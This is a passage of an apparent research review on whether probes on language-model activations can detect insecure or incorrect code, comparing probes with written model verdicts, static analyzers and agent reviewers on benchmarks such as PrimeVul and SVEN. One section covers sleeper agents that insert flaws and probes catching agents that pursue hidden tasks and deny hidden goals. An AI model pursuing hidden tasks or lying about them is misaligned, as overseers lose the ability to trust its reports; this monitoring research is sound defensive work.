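Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, tested a probe on new tasks, but for functional correctness rather than security. Qwen3-4B attempted 444 programming problems, and the probe used the model's activations at the last token of each prompt to predict whether the code would pass its tests. The probe's AUC was 0.881, compared with 0.657 for prompt length alone. It still scored 0.842 after Di Cicco removed the linear effect of length from the activations.

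Part of this success may come from recognizing hard problems, since the problems varied in difficulty. Difficulty probably predicts security flaws less well. On SusVibes, for example, OpenCode with GPT-5.4 wrote working code for nearly all the tasks, but most of that code was insecure.

Signals for functional correctness can also weaken on unfamiliar data. *On LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (Ribeiro, Devanbu and colleagues, 2025) computed a direction in the models' activations from pairs of correct and incorrect solutions, then used it to choose the correct program from four candidates. On BigCodeBench, this method chose correctly 50% to 56% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 27.5% for random choice. Choosing by the models' stated confidence was correct at most 41% of the time. When the direction was computed from a simpler benchmark instead, accuracy fell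 to between 26% and 48%, slightly below random choice for one of the four models.

### Deliberate and accidental flaws

An activation monitor for the writer can detect only what the writer's activations contain. What they contain probably depends on why the flaw is there:

| Origin of the flaw | What the activations may contain | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The model has instructions or training to insert it | The plan to insert it | Sleeper agents |
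| The model makes a mistake it could recognize | Signs of the flaw, if recognition happens during writing | MD5 used for passwords |
| The model makes a mistake it cannot recognize | Only a representation of the code it wrote | A permission rule in a file the model has not read |

Probes work best on deliberate behavior. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect "knowing falsehoods", statements that a model makes while believing them to be false. They tested the probes on agents instructed to carry out a hidden task alongside the user's task. After each action, they added a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared the probe's scores for the answers "yes" and "no". On the SHADE-Arena benchmark, the AUC for detecting actions after the hidden task began was 0.987.

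The best monitor that read only the agent's actions reached 0.977, so the activations added little in that test. They added much more in a test where two models denied having the same hidden goal, and the denial was true for only one of them. The models' visible text was the same, so it could not be used to tell them apart, but a probe did so with an AUC of 0.995.

Only the activations of the model writing the code can provide information about its intentions. But whether code is insecure depends on what it does and where it runs, not on what the writer intended. If an agent leaves out a permission check by mistake and then reports that the code is secure, it doesn't know that its report is false, and the probes that Hollinsworth and colleagues built are not designed to catch that kind of false statement. Almost all the flaws in the benchmark results from earlier sections were probably accidental,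 since the agents had no instructions to write insecure code.

Many accidental flaws are of types that models can recognize. In *Broken by Default* (2026), models reviewed 89 of their own programs that the automated prover Z3 had shown to be vulnerable, and they identified 70 (79%) as vulnerable. Some of these correct verdicts may have been lucky, because models asked to look for vulnerabilities often report them in safe code too, as GPT-o3 Mini did on the CASTLE benchmark.

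A model may recognize a flaw during review that its activations did not register during writing, because a request to look for vulnerabilities changes what the model computes when it reads the code. The 79% is therefore not a valid estimate of how many flaws a monitor on the writing model's activations would catch.

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before their answer, which gives a more direct view of what they consider while working. *SecReason* (2026) found that between 5.4% and 61.1% of the runs whose reasoning mentioned security terms still ended in insecure code. Considering security therefore does not guarantee secure code. A monitoring probe that responded whenever the model considered security would also raise alerts on the runs that produced secure code.

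An accidental flaw may not make the model less certain of its code either. *SPLASH* (2026) measures uncertainty by averaging the improbability a model assigns to each token in a program, and argues that low uncertainty is little evidence of security. A model that has seen an insecure way of building a query thousands of times may reproduce it with high confidence. Agents may also be highly confident when they copy a project's vulnerable original code from memory, as GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Fable 5 often did on LSCBench.

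A probe could still detect some mistakes that the model writing the code does not represent as mistakes. In `find_account`, the model's activations might represent that `email` comes from a web request and that `query` is an SQL command containing it, but not that the combination is dangerous. A probe trained on enough labeled examples could learn that this combination often means an SQL injection vulnerability. The link between the combination and the vulnerability would then come from the probe's training, much as it comes from a written rule in a taint-tracking analyzer.

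In that case, the monitor would not need activations from the model that wrote the code, because another model reading the finished function could represent the same facts. The first model's activations would be more useful only where the user's request or the rest of the conversation contained relevant information that the second model did not receive.

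## Can a reviewing model's activations tell insecure code from secure code?

Given a vulnerable function and its repaired version, a probe on a reviewing model's activations can pick out the vulnerable one more often than chance, and usually more often than the same model can when asked. Probes are much less accurate when given only one function. Some of their success also comes from detecting the extra code that a typical repair adds, rather than the flaw itself.

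Researchers can test a reviewing model without running an AI agent. They use public collections of real vulnerabilities that pair each vulnerable function with its fixed version. Most of this code predates AI agents, as does most of the code used to test static analyzers.

### Tests with equal numbers of good and bad functions

In 2025, *A Mixture of Linear Corrections Generates Secure Code* compared two ways of using the same model to detect vulnerable code. In the first, the researchers described a type of flaw to the model, gave it four solved examples and asked for a yes or no. In the second, they trained a separate probe for each type of flaw on the model's activations at the last token, using about 50 to 150 examples per probe. The code came from SVEN and covered nine types of flaw, with equal numbers of vulnerable and secure functions. The table shows the accuracy for three sizes of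 Qwen2.5-Coder, where "B" stands for billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model.

| Method | 3B | 7B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model | 51% | 49% | 40% |
| Probe, model reads only the code | 66% | 68% | 75% |
| Probe, model also reads solved examples | 69% | 79% | 82% |

The answers were no more accurate than guessing, which would score 50%. The 14B model scored 40% partly because formatting problems made 27% of its answers unusable. A Claude model did little better than guessing, recognizing 63% of the vulnerable functions but only 43% of the secure ones.

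Each probe had to detect only one known type of flaw, which made its task easier than a monitor's. A monitor would have to run all nine probes on every function, and their false alarms would add up. If each probe wrongly flagged 18% of safe functions, and the errors were independent, the nine together would flag 83% of safe functions. Real errors probably overlap, which would lower that figure.

Melo, Mamede and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful for Java Function Bug Detection?*, tried features instead of a direct probe. They ran buggy and repaired Java functions through two small models, GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2B, and used existing sparse autoencoders to turn the activations into features. They kept the features that differed most between the buggy and repaired versions, then trained a simple classifier on them. They report F1, which combines precision and recall:

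F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The best F1 scores were 0.89 on GitBug-Java, 0.76 on Defects4J and 0.67 on a version of the HumanEval benchmark with artificial bugs. These scores are less impressive than they look, because when half the functions are buggy, flagging all of them gives 50% precision, 100% recall and an F1 of 0.67, the same as the HumanEval score. GitBug-Java also has only 90 bugs, and the researchers kept just a fifth of each dataset for testing.

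The study also covers bugs in general, most of which an attacker could not exploit. In one example, a function that builds a database address adds a slash even when there is no database name. A GPT-2 feature was especially active where the function joins the parts of the address. The repaired version joins the same parts, so the feature may respond to address-building code whether or not it contains the bug. Melo and colleagues warn that their features may reflect superficial patterns, since other researchers have extracted features that look just as interpretable from models with random weights.

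### When vulnerable functions are rare

Vulnerable functions are much rarer in real projects than in these balanced tests. Shan, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, tested detectors on a version of PrimeVul in which only one function in 45 was vulnerable. They argue that models do represent vulnerabilities internally, but that a much stronger representation of what the code does masks the signal, a problem they call "signal submersion".

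The researchers compared the average activation vectors of vulnerable and safe functions at each layer. In the deeper layers, the difference between these two averages was less than 5% as long as the average vector for all functions.

That percentage does not by itself make flaws hard to detect. The overall average is the same for every function, so the constant in a linear probe can cancel it out. Variation between functions for reasons unrelated to security is a bigger obstacle. Shan and colleagues measured this too, by scoring each function according to its position along the direction from safe to vulnerable:

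signal-to-noise ratio = (average vulnerable score − average safe score)² / (variance of vulnerable scores + variance of safe scores)

If both sets of scores follow bell curves, a ratio of 0.15 corresponds to an AUC of about 0.65, and a ratio of 1 corresponds to an AUC of about 0.84. The measured ratio peaked in the middle layers and fell in the later ones, so a monitor that reads only the last layer may miss the clearest signal.

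The SAGE method tries to recover this signal with a sparse autoencoder for each layer. Shan and colleagues trained each autoencoder together with a classifier that predicts whether the code is vulnerable, which favors features that help with detection. They did this because an ordinary autoencoder learns only to reproduce the activations, so it may discard a faint security signal that contributes little to them. About 220 features were enough to reach 95% of the method's best performance.

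The table compares SAGE with other methods on the 24,788 PrimeVul test functions. The false positive rates are calculated from the published results.

| Method | Recall | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, asked | 79% | 77% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, linear probe | 74% | 26% | 6% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, SAGE | 32% | 3% | 19% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, asked | 85% | 38% | 5% |

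When asked to identify vulnerable functions, the small model flagged safe ones almost as often as vulnerable ones. A linear probe on the same model did much better, but about 6,200 of its 6,600 alerts were still false.

SAGE had three times the precision of the linear probe but caught less than half as many flaws. Most of this difference could come from the choice of threshold. If the linear probe's scores for safe and vulnerable functions follow bell curves with equal spreads, raising its threshold until it flags only 3% of safe functions would give a recall of about 28%, close to SAGE's 32%. By the same calculation, Claude Opus 4.5's written verdicts separated vulnerable from safe functions about as well as either method. Probing a small model may therefore reveal no more than asking a stronger model to review the code.

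SAGE's results varied greatly between datasets. On BigVul, an older collection, its precision was 77–87% and its recall 69–78%. On PreciseBugs, where the test files date from after January 2023, it flagged 68–85% of the vulnerable files but also 55–77% of the safe ones. Shan and colleagues suggest that the underlying models lacked knowledge of newer attacks. The PreciseBugs samples also came from files averaging about 900 lines, not single functions. When a file was too long, Shan and colleagues kept only a 4,096-token window, centered on the flaw or its repair where possible.

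BigVul may also be easier to classify because of flaws in its data. Researchers have found that 20% to 71% of the labels in such datasets are inaccurate, and that classifiers can exploit patterns unrelated to security. Shan and colleagues removed training functions that closely resembled test functions, which reduces memorization but does not correct the labels.

### Types of flaw that the probe has not seen

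A useful monitor would also have to detect types of flaw absent from its training data. Wiryadi tested this with five open models as reviewers. Probes were trained on the models' activations for Python functions from SVEN with four types of flaw: path traversal, command injection, cross-site scripting and SQL injection. On new functions with the same types of flaw, the probes had AUCs of 0.77 to 0.85 and were right 72–77% of the time. When asked for a yes or no, the models themselves were right only 49–52% of the time.

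The main test used PatchEval, a collection of disclosed vulnerabilities and their repairs. Wiryadi selected 234 Python vulnerabilities that had none of the four training labels. In 147 of these, the repair changed only one function, so the probe could score the function before and after. The table shows how often each method gave the vulnerable version the higher score.

| Reviewer | Probe, new types of flaw | Probe, familiar types | Best question, new types |
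|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 61.2% | 75.9% | 57.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 66.2% | 79.8% | 56.5% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 33B | 60.8% | 64.5% | 44.7% |
| Devstral-Small | 66.9% | 67.1% | 53.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.4% | 66.3% | 56.2% |

All five probes beat the 50% expected from guessing, but not by much. The lowest-scoring probe got about 90 of the 147 pairs right, while guessing would get 73 or 74. With so few pairs, the differences between the five models could easily be due to chance.

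The two Qwen probes did about 14 percentage points better on familiar types of flaw than on new ones, so part of what they had learned was specific to the familiar types. The other three lost at most four points. The comparison is imperfect because the familiar set also includes vulnerabilities whose repairs changed several functions.

Wiryadi asked each model about the functions in three ways: with no examples, with a few solved examples, and with instructions to reason step by step. He read the answer both from the word the model wrote and from the probabilities it gave to "yes" and "no" just before writing it. These probabilities can differ between two functions even when the model writes "yes" for both.

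The written verdicts rarely distinguished the vulnerable version from the repair correctly. Depending on the model and the question, both versions received the same verdict in 72% to 97% of pairs. The model flagged the vulnerable version and cleared the repair in only 1% to 13%.

The probabilities were more informative, particularly when the model reasoned first. All five probes still did better, but their lead over step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant for only one model, DeepSeek-Coder, which also failed to follow the instructions most often. The evidence that a probe beats a written yes or no is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it beats every way of questioning the same model.

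In preliminary runs, the probes performed at chance on types of flaw found mainly in C and C++. Wiryadi leaves open whether the cause was the language, the number of examples or the type of flaw. The language alone is unlikely to be the cause, because two later studies found that probes could rank pairs of C functions well above chance.

### Ranking a pair and judging one function

The widest gap between the two tasks is the one from the first section, in the 2026 study of C code by Melo and colleagues: a win-rate of 87–88%, but an AUC of only about 0.65 for isolated functions. An invented example with eight functions reproduces both figures:

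| Function | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repaired version | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 |
| Vulnerable version | 22 | 32 | 42 | 52 | 62 | 72 | 82 | 77 |

The vulnerable version scores higher than the repaired one for every function except H, so the probe ranks seven of the eight pairs correctly, or 87.5%. AUC compares each vulnerable version with all eight repaired versions, which makes 64 comparisons. A's vulnerable version scores higher than two repaired versions, B's scores higher than three, and so on, for a total of 42. The AUC is therefore 42/64, or 0.66.

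The flaw usually adds 12 points, but the repaired versions differ from one another by up to 70. With a threshold of 45, a monitor would catch five of the eight flaws and also flag four of the eight repaired functions. With a threshold of 75, it would catch two flaws, in G and H, and still flag the repaired version of H.

The activations do contain a strong signal about the kind of code. Melo and colleagues trained classifiers to tell two types of flaw apart, such as buffer overflows and path traversal, and the median AUC was about 0.88. The samples included no secure code, as in the similar test by Wendlinger and colleagues, so the classifiers may have recognized what the code did rather than its flaws. What a function does therefore seems to affect its activations more than whether it is secure, which would explain the large differences between functions in the example.

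A small neural network, which is more flexible than the linear probe, did about as well when trained on the same activations, with an AUC of 0.64. How the researchers combined the tokens mattered more, changing the AUC by 0.117. Larger networks or other ways of combining tokens might do better.

A direction in the activations computed from one group of flaws also worked on other groups, ranking 84% of the pairs in another group correctly on average. For injection flaws, the figure was only 70–75%. This may help explain Wiryadi's lower results, because that study trained its probes only on flaws in handling untrusted input, including three types of injection. But the two studies used different languages and data, which could also explain the difference.

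The direction barely changed between the third layer and the 23rd. The model has done little processing by the third layer, so the signal could come from something simple in the text. That would fit Melo and colleagues' caution that the direction may partly reflect edits in general.

### What the probe responds to

Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026), in *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, tested more directly whether a model's activations can tell insecure code from secure code. They assembled 5,705 pairs of C and C++ functions from three sources and used 1,000 of them to compare methods on six open models. They trained linear probes on each function's average activations, with no project appearing in both the training and test data. The probes ranked 81–82% of the pairs correctly.

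But the repaired version was longer in 87.5% of the pairs, so always labeling the shorter version as vulnerable would beat every probe. A high win rate on such a dataset is therefore weak evidence that a probe recognizes flaws.

Repairs often make code longer because they add a missing check, as in this invented C function:

```c
int copy_name(char *dst, const char *src, size_t n) {
    if (n > NAME_LIMIT) return -1;   /* added by the repair */
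    memcpy(dst, src, n);
    return 0;
}
```

Without the second line, the function copies as many bytes as the caller requests, even if they do not fit. A probe could rank this pair correctly by detecting the missing size check, or by responding to the function's length, the word `return`, or `if` statements in general.

To tell these explanations apart, Cichoń and Dmitruk grouped the pairs by how much the length changed. They also compared the probes with a classifier based on word counts, which gives more weight to rarer words and ignores word order. The probe results cover 67 models.

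| Pairs | Number of pairs | Probes | Word counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lengths within 5% of each other | 564 | 72–83%, median 78% | 64% |
| Lengths differ by 5–20% | 319 | 80–89% | 85% |
| Lengths differ by more than 20% | 117 | about 85% | about 85% |
| Repair removed code | 125 | 41–64%, median 55% | 45% |

The last row overlaps with the others, because it groups pairs by the direction of the change instead of its size.

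Length cannot explain the result in the first row, since the two versions are almost equally long. Word counts explain part of it, but the probes still do 14 percentage points better than word counts. That advantage disappears on pairs with larger differences in length.

When the repair removed code, the median probe was right only 55% of the time, close to guessing. Suppose a function writes a user's password to a log file, and the repair deletes that line. A probe that had learned to treat missing code as a sign of danger could not use that cue to identify the insecure version, and might even rate the repaired version as less secure. The result shows that these probes do not recognize vulnerability across all types of repair.

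Matching lengths does not remove the influence of added code. Adding a one-line check to a 60-line function changes its length by less than 5%, so the repair still adds code in many of the length-matched pairs. The 78% may therefore come largely from recognizing typical additions, such as size and null-pointer checks.

The evidence supports only a narrower finding, that when a repair adds code, the activations contain information about the change that length and word counts do not capture. This information could still be useful because a missing check is a common kind of vulnerability. But a probe that responds to checks in general might pass an insecure function that has five irrelevant checks and flag a safe one that needs none. Ranking tests cannot reveal this error because both versions of a function share nearly all their other code.

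Cichoń and Dmitruk trained their probes on all the pairs, then tested them on the length-matched ones. Training on length-matched pairs alone would show whether a probe can learn the signal without help from length. Probing a network with random weights would show how much of the signal depends on what the model learned about code. Cichoń and Dmitruk list both experiments as missing from their study.

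The same objection applies to the other studies. Wiryadi reports no check for length or added code. Melo and colleagues used vulnerable functions that were longer on average than the non-vulnerable ones, but they published length-adjusted figures only for isolated functions. It is unknown whether their win rate would also fall on repairs that remove code.

### Activations and written verdicts

Cichoń and Dmitruk also tested written verdicts from 68 models, including commercial ones whose activations are not public. Each model judged the two versions in each pair separately. The table shows the results for four models on the 1,000 pairs.

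| Model | Flagged both | Cleared both | Right on both | Wrong on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 82% | 5% | 11% | 2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 53% | 27% | 18% | 2% |
| Grok 4.3 | 53% | 18% | 25% | 4% |
| Qwen3 8B | 44% | 24% | 21% | 11% |

Even the strongest models usually gave both versions the same verdict. Of the 68 models, 64 did so more often than their overall flagging rates would predict. Cichoń and Dmitruk conclude that the verdicts depend mainly on the code the two versions share. A model may flag a function that copies memory with or without the added check, much as a pattern-matching analyzer does.

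Common measures such as F1 can hide this failure. GPT-5.2 had the highest F1 of the seven commercial and large open models in the main comparison, at 0.67, but a model that flagged everything would get the same score. Across models and datasets, F1 rose with the share of pairs in which a model flagged both versions, but was almost unrelated to the share in which it classified both correctly.

Results were more encouraging in the rare cases where a model gave different verdicts. Claude Opus 4.8 was right in 90% (177 of 196), compared with 65% for Qwen3 8B (207 of 319). The larger model could therefore distinguish some repairs quite reliably, but it seldom changed its verdict.

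Cichoń and Dmitruk converted the verdicts into rankings to compare them with probes, treating equal verdicts as coin flips. For the six open models they also probed, the written verdicts ranked 50–57% of pairs correctly, while the probes ranked 81–82%. Ranking by the probabilities of "yes" and "no" did no better, at 45–55%.

Activation oracles, which are language models with extra training to answer questions about another set of activations, did not help either. When asked whether activations came from vulnerable code, they ranked only 43–52% of pairs correctly. Even when asked directly about added checks, they barely detected them. The probes' success therefore depended on training with labeled examples of vulnerable and repaired code.

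That training makes the comparison uneven. The probes had learned from hundreds of pairs in the same collection, including the pattern that repairs tend to add code, while the models were asked only a general question about security. The probes also only had to rank the two versions in each pair, whereas the models had to give a correct verdict on each function. Showing a model both versions together and asking which is vulnerable would match the ranking task more closely, but neither Wiryadi nor Cichoń and Dmitruk did this.

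Some of the pairs may also be impossible to judge from the code provided. Cichoń and Dmitruk cite earlier work that manually inspected functions and found that many are vulnerable only because of how other code calls them. Lbath and Amini, whose results are in the next section, give their reviewer more of the surrounding context.

### Small models and frontier models

Most of the models probed in these studies had 15 billion parameters or fewer, and the largest had about 36 billion. None was a frontier model, because outsiders cannot read the activations of closed models.

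The evidence is mixed on whether larger reviewing models do better. In *A Mixture of Linear Corrections Generates Secure Code*, accuracy rose from 69% with a 3B model to 82% with a 14B model. Cichoń and Dmitruk found almost no difference between 1.7B and 14B Qwen3 models, which judged 80.5% and 81.6% of pairs correctly. In the C study by Melo and colleagues, 7B models and models about twice that size both had win-rates of about 86%. Wiryadi's largest reviewer, a 33B model, had the lowest win-rate on new types of flaw.

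Despite these flat results, a frontier model's activations could still be more informative. If a probe succeeds mainly by recognizing added code, even a very small model may represent everything it needs, and a larger model's better understanding of the flaw would not raise the score. Repairs that remove code would be a better test, because probes on small models are close to guessing there. Claude Opus 4.8's verdicts were more accurate in the few pairs where they differed, which is a reason to expect that larger models represent some flaws better, but nobody has published a probe result that confirms this.

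## What happened when both were run on the same code?

Only one published study appears to have tested an activation monitor and static analyzers on the same functions. The monitor did better, but neither approach did well. In October 2026, Lbath and Amini reported that their monitor, REVA, correctly classified 60.0% of a set of C and C++ functions. Three free analyzers, Semgrep, Cppcheck and Flawfinder, scored between 50.8% and 51.3%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

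### How REVA scores a function

REVA reads the activations of a reviewing model, so it can check finished code from any source. It first builds a prompt that contains:

- the function itself
- a threat model, which describes the inputs an attacker controls, the role of the surrounding module and the checks the module normally makes
- any Semgrep findings for the function
- the places that call the function, the helper functions it calls, and related definitions from the same file.

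AI agents write the threat model in advance, once per project. The median prompt has 3,840 tokens, of which 601 are the function's code.

The reviewing model processes this prompt in a single pass and generates no text. REVA collects activation vectors at four evenly spaced layers, from 38% to 85% of the way through the model, and stops the pass after the last one. It keeps only the vectors for the function's own tokens, which can still carry information from earlier parts of the prompt. It then reduces each vector to 1,024 numbers and joins each token's four vectors into one of 4,096 numbers.

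A small network called an attention probe turns these numbers into one risk score. It has eight parts, called heads, and each computes a weighted average over the tokens, with weights that depend on the tokens' activations. The weighting matters because a flaw may involve very few tokens. If six tokens in a 600-token function reveal a missing size check, they make up 1% of a plain average, but a head can learn to give them most of the weight. When Lbath and Amini replaced the weighted averages with a plain average, accuracy on their validation data fell by 4.2 percentage points.

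The probe was trained on 3,789 pairs of vulnerable and safe functions from PrimeVul. It was trained both to classify each function correctly and to score the vulnerable version in each pair above the safe one. In the final test, it scored each function separately.

### The result

The test used the 435 pairs (870 functions) in PrimeVul's test set. The two versions in a pair share at least 80% of their text, according to *AEGIS* (2026), which describes another detector tested on PrimeVul. Lbath and Amini settled REVA's design before scoring the test set.

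REVA did best with the open model GLM-5.3-Flash, with an accuracy of 60.0% and a false positive rate of 40.0%. Since half the functions are vulnerable, these two figures determine the recall:

accuracy = (recall + 1 − false positive rate) / 2

recall = 2 × 0.600 − 1 + 0.400 = 0.60

REVA therefore flagged 261 of the 435 vulnerable functions and 174 of the 435 safe ones. The published pair results break this down further:

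| Verdicts on the pair | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 97 | 22.3% |
| Both functions flagged | 164 | 37.7% |
| Both functions cleared | 164 | 37.7% |
| Both wrong | 10 | 2.3% |

REVA gave both versions the same verdict in three quarters of the pairs. It still told the versions apart in a larger share of pairs than much stronger models did when Cichoń and Dmitruk tested them on 200 of the same pairs. Grok 4.3 got both versions right in 18% of those pairs, Claude Opus 4.8 in 9% and GPT-5.2 in 8%. But those models were not trained on PrimeVul and saw only the function.

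Lbath and Amini take REVA's low rate of reversed verdicts as a sign that the probe detects the vulnerability itself. But a probe that responded to added code, as Cichoń and Dmitruk's probes seemed to, would also reverse few pairs. PrimeVul supplied 423 of the 1,000 pairs in Lbath and Amini's experiment, and they do not report separate results for repairs that remove code or for pairs of equal length.

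Lbath and Amini do not explain how they set REVA's threshold for flagging a function. REVA's recall and false positive rate add up to 100% with each of three reviewing models and with a combination of two. Half of the 870 test functions were vulnerable, so this means REVA flagged 435 functions each time, to within about one. A threshold chosen in advance would be unlikely to do that four times, but flagging the higher-scoring half of the test functions would always do it. If Lbath and Amini set the threshold that way, they relied on knowing that half the functions were vulnerable, which a monitor in everyday use would not know.

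### Why the analyzers scored close to 50%

An analyzer that never gives a warning would score exactly 50% on this test, because it would be right about every safe function and wrong about every vulnerable one. An analyzer that flags everything would also score 50%. Only pairs with two different verdicts can move the score:

accuracy = 50% + (share of pairs with both right − share with both wrong) / 2

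The difference in parentheses is 87 pairs for REVA (97 minus 10) but only about 7 to 11 for the analyzers, so the analyzers almost never distinguished a vulnerable function from its safe version. The test does not show whether they warned about both versions or neither. A tool that warned about both could still direct a reviewer to risky code, while one that warned about neither would be useless.

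Lbath and Amini do not report the analyzers' recall or false positive rates, so REVA's recall cannot be compared directly with theirs at the same false positive rate. A rough calculation suggests the gap between them would be smaller than the accuracy figures imply. If the best analyzer flags 10% of the safe functions, its accuracy of 51.3% implies a recall of about 13%. REVA's recall at that false positive rate would be about 22%, assuming its scores for vulnerable and safe functions follow bell curves with equal spreads.

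The result also depends on which safe functions are in the test. A repaired function usually still copies memory or handles outside input, so it looks much riskier than ordinary code. In the study by Lipp and colleagues, Flawfinder caught almost 30% of real vulnerabilities, counting coincidental warnings, and flagged about 5% of functions. Those rates would give about 62% accuracy on a test with equal numbers of vulnerable and ordinary functions, whereas Flawfinder scored near 50% on the PrimeVul pairs.

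Probes also score better when the safe functions are ordinary ones. In the test by Shan and colleagues, where nearly all the safe functions were ordinary, a linear probe caught 74% of the vulnerable functions and wrongly flagged 26% of the safe ones. That is equivalent to 74% accuracy on a test with equal numbers of vulnerable and safe functions. Nobody has published results for REVA and the analyzers on ordinary functions from the same projects, a test that would be closer to how a team would use them.

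The comparison also covers only C and C++ and analyzers with general-purpose rules. It leaves out commercial tools and CodeQL, although including CodeQL might not have changed the result, because it barely distinguished vulnerable code from repaired code in the test by Tang and colleagues. Rules written for a particular project or framework might have done better. *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (2026) describes a small test on four WordPress plugins, in which the free version of Semgrep found none of four known vulnerabilities and a prompted language model found three. Semgrep reported 19 other issues in the plugins. The paper notes that Semgrep might have found more with custom or more advanced rules.

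### Training data and context

REVA had an advantage over the analyzers because its probe was trained on thousands of examples from the same dataset. Its accuracy still fell on newer code. With GLM-5.3-Flash, it was 66.2% in cross-validation and 60.0% on the test set, so the margin over guessing fell from 16 points to 10. Cross-validation repeatedly trains a probe on part of the development data and tests it on the rest.

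Lbath and Amini think the likely reason is that PrimeVul splits its data by date, so the test functions are newer than the training functions. Unfamiliar projects caused a smaller drop, with cross-validation accuracy falling by 1.3 to 2.7 points when no project appeared in both the training and evaluation data. This test does not cover code from AI agents, which would be a further change from the training data.

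The extra context made surprisingly little difference. In tests on the validation data with Muse-Glimmer-30B, another of the reviewing models, removing information from the surrounding project lowered accuracy by 1.0 point, and removing everything except the function lowered it by 1.9 points. Neither drop was statistically significant, but the validation set's 480 pairs are too few to detect such small effects reliably. The removed context included Semgrep's findings, so REVA's lead over Semgrep did not come from building on Semgrep's warnings.

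The functions in PrimeVul are short. Lbath and Amini expect context to matter more when a vulnerability involves several functions, as many in SusVibes do.

The probe mattered much more than the context. When Lbath and Amini gave the same models the same prompt and asked for a yes or no answer, accuracy on the test set was 7.4 to 8.7 points lower than with the probe. Wiryadi's similar comparison did not include an analyzer.

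### A similar test on AI-written programs

The closest comparable experiment uses a reviewing model's token probabilities instead of its activations. *SPLASH* has one model read a finished program under two instructions, one to review its security and one to review its style. It does not let the model write a new version. It measures how likely the model would be to reproduce each token of the existing program under each instruction, then calculates what it calls audit pressure:

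audit pressure = log(probability under style review) − log(probability under security review)

In one example, a program passes a user's input to `eval`, which can run it as code. The style reviewer gave the program's next token a probability of 51%, but the security reviewer gave it less than 1% and put more probability on a safer way to read the input. With natural logarithms, the audit pressure on that token is at least log(0.51/0.01), or 3.9. SPLASH adds up the positive audit pressure values within each statement and uses the highest total as the program's score.

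The comparison with analyzers covered 3,506 working programs written by six models. Security tests showed which were insecure, so the labels did not depend on an analyzer. The table shows what share of the insecure programs each method flagged at a false positive rate of 12%.

| Method | Recall |
|---|---|
| Bandit, Semgrep, Cppcheck and Flawfinder together | 18% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, asked to name vulnerable lines | 21% |
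| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, probability of "yes" | 27% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, audit pressure | 32% |
| Audit pressure and analyzers together | 37% |

At the same false positive rate, the reviewing model found nearly twice as many insecure programs as the four analyzers, and the model and analyzers together found a few more. GPT-5.6 Sol may have been at a disadvantage because it named lines without giving a graded score.

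A model calculates its token probabilities from its activations, so the activations contain at least as much information as the probabilities. A probe trained on activations could in principle do as well as audit pressure, but the study did not train one. SPLASH needs no labeled examples of insecure code, and it can point to a line. Across 4,091 insecure programs, it ranked the vulnerable statement first 58% of the time, compared with 9% for random order. The 58% probably overstates its accuracy, because most of the labels came from analyzers and so leave out flaws that analyzers cannot locate.

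Even with these advantages, SPLASH missed about two thirds of the insecure programs at the 12% false positive rate. The task explained 57% of the variation in whether a working program was insecure, while the model that wrote the program explained only 6%. SPLASH therefore works better for choosing among several solutions to the same task. When a task had both secure and insecure solutions, SPLASH picked a secure one 74% of the time, compared with 56% for the analyzers and 54% for a random choice.

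### Agents that reason about the code

An AI agent can also review a function by gathering information and reasoning about it in writing. Lbath and Amini tested two such systems on the same pairs and with the same reviewing models as REVA. VulTriage looks up descriptions of common flaws and adds a description of how data moves through the function, using three calls to the model. VulAgent has several specialized agents suggest possible flaws and check them against the project's code, using about nine calls. The recall figures below are calculated from the published accuracy and false positive rates.

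| Method and model | Accuracy | Recall | False positive rate | Time per function | Cost per 1,000 functions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REVA, GLM-5.3-Flash | 60.0% | 60.0% | 40.0% | 1.3 seconds | $1.30 |
| VulTriage, GLM-5.3-Flash | 59.2% | 64.4% | 46.0% | 6 minutes | $13 |
| VulAgent, GLM-5.3-Flash | 52.8% | 25.4% | 19.8% | 58 minutes | $98 |
| REVA, Qwen3.8-27B | 59.5% | 59.5% | 40.5% | 0.9 seconds | $0.90 |
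| VulTriage, Qwen3.8-27B | 53.9% | 83.2% | 75.4% | 9 minutes | $61 |
| VulAgent, Qwen3.8-27B | 54.5% | 41.2% | 32.2% | 94 minutes | $307 |

With GLM-5.3-Flash, REVA and VulTriage were effectively tied, since the 0.8-point difference could easily be due to chance. VulTriage labeled both functions correctly in more pairs (26.0% versus 22.3%) but also reversed the labels in more pairs (7.6% versus 2.3%). With the other two models, REVA was clearly more accurate than both agent systems.

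The differences in speed and cost are real but somewhat overstated. Lbath and Amini measured the times while running many requests in parallel, which makes each one slower. They also compared the price of renting a processor for REVA with what companies charge for access to the agents' models. REVA's cost matches its running time at $3.50 an hour, so it does not include writing the threat models. VulAgent's recall was lower because the agents often ran out of room for their reasoning, and functions without a verdict counted as safe.

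VulTriage's accuracy varied by 5.6 points across the three models, and REVA's by 1.1. A reasoning agent seems to depend more on the strength of the underlying model, so one running on a frontier model might overtake the probe. The VulTriage paper reports 63.6% with GPT-4o, but Lbath and Amini could not reproduce that result.

The procedure around the model also affects the results. *MetaVul* (2026) used an automated search to find a better procedure for a single reviewing agent. With GPT-4o, the resulting procedure separated more PrimeVul pairs than earlier language-model detectors using the same model.

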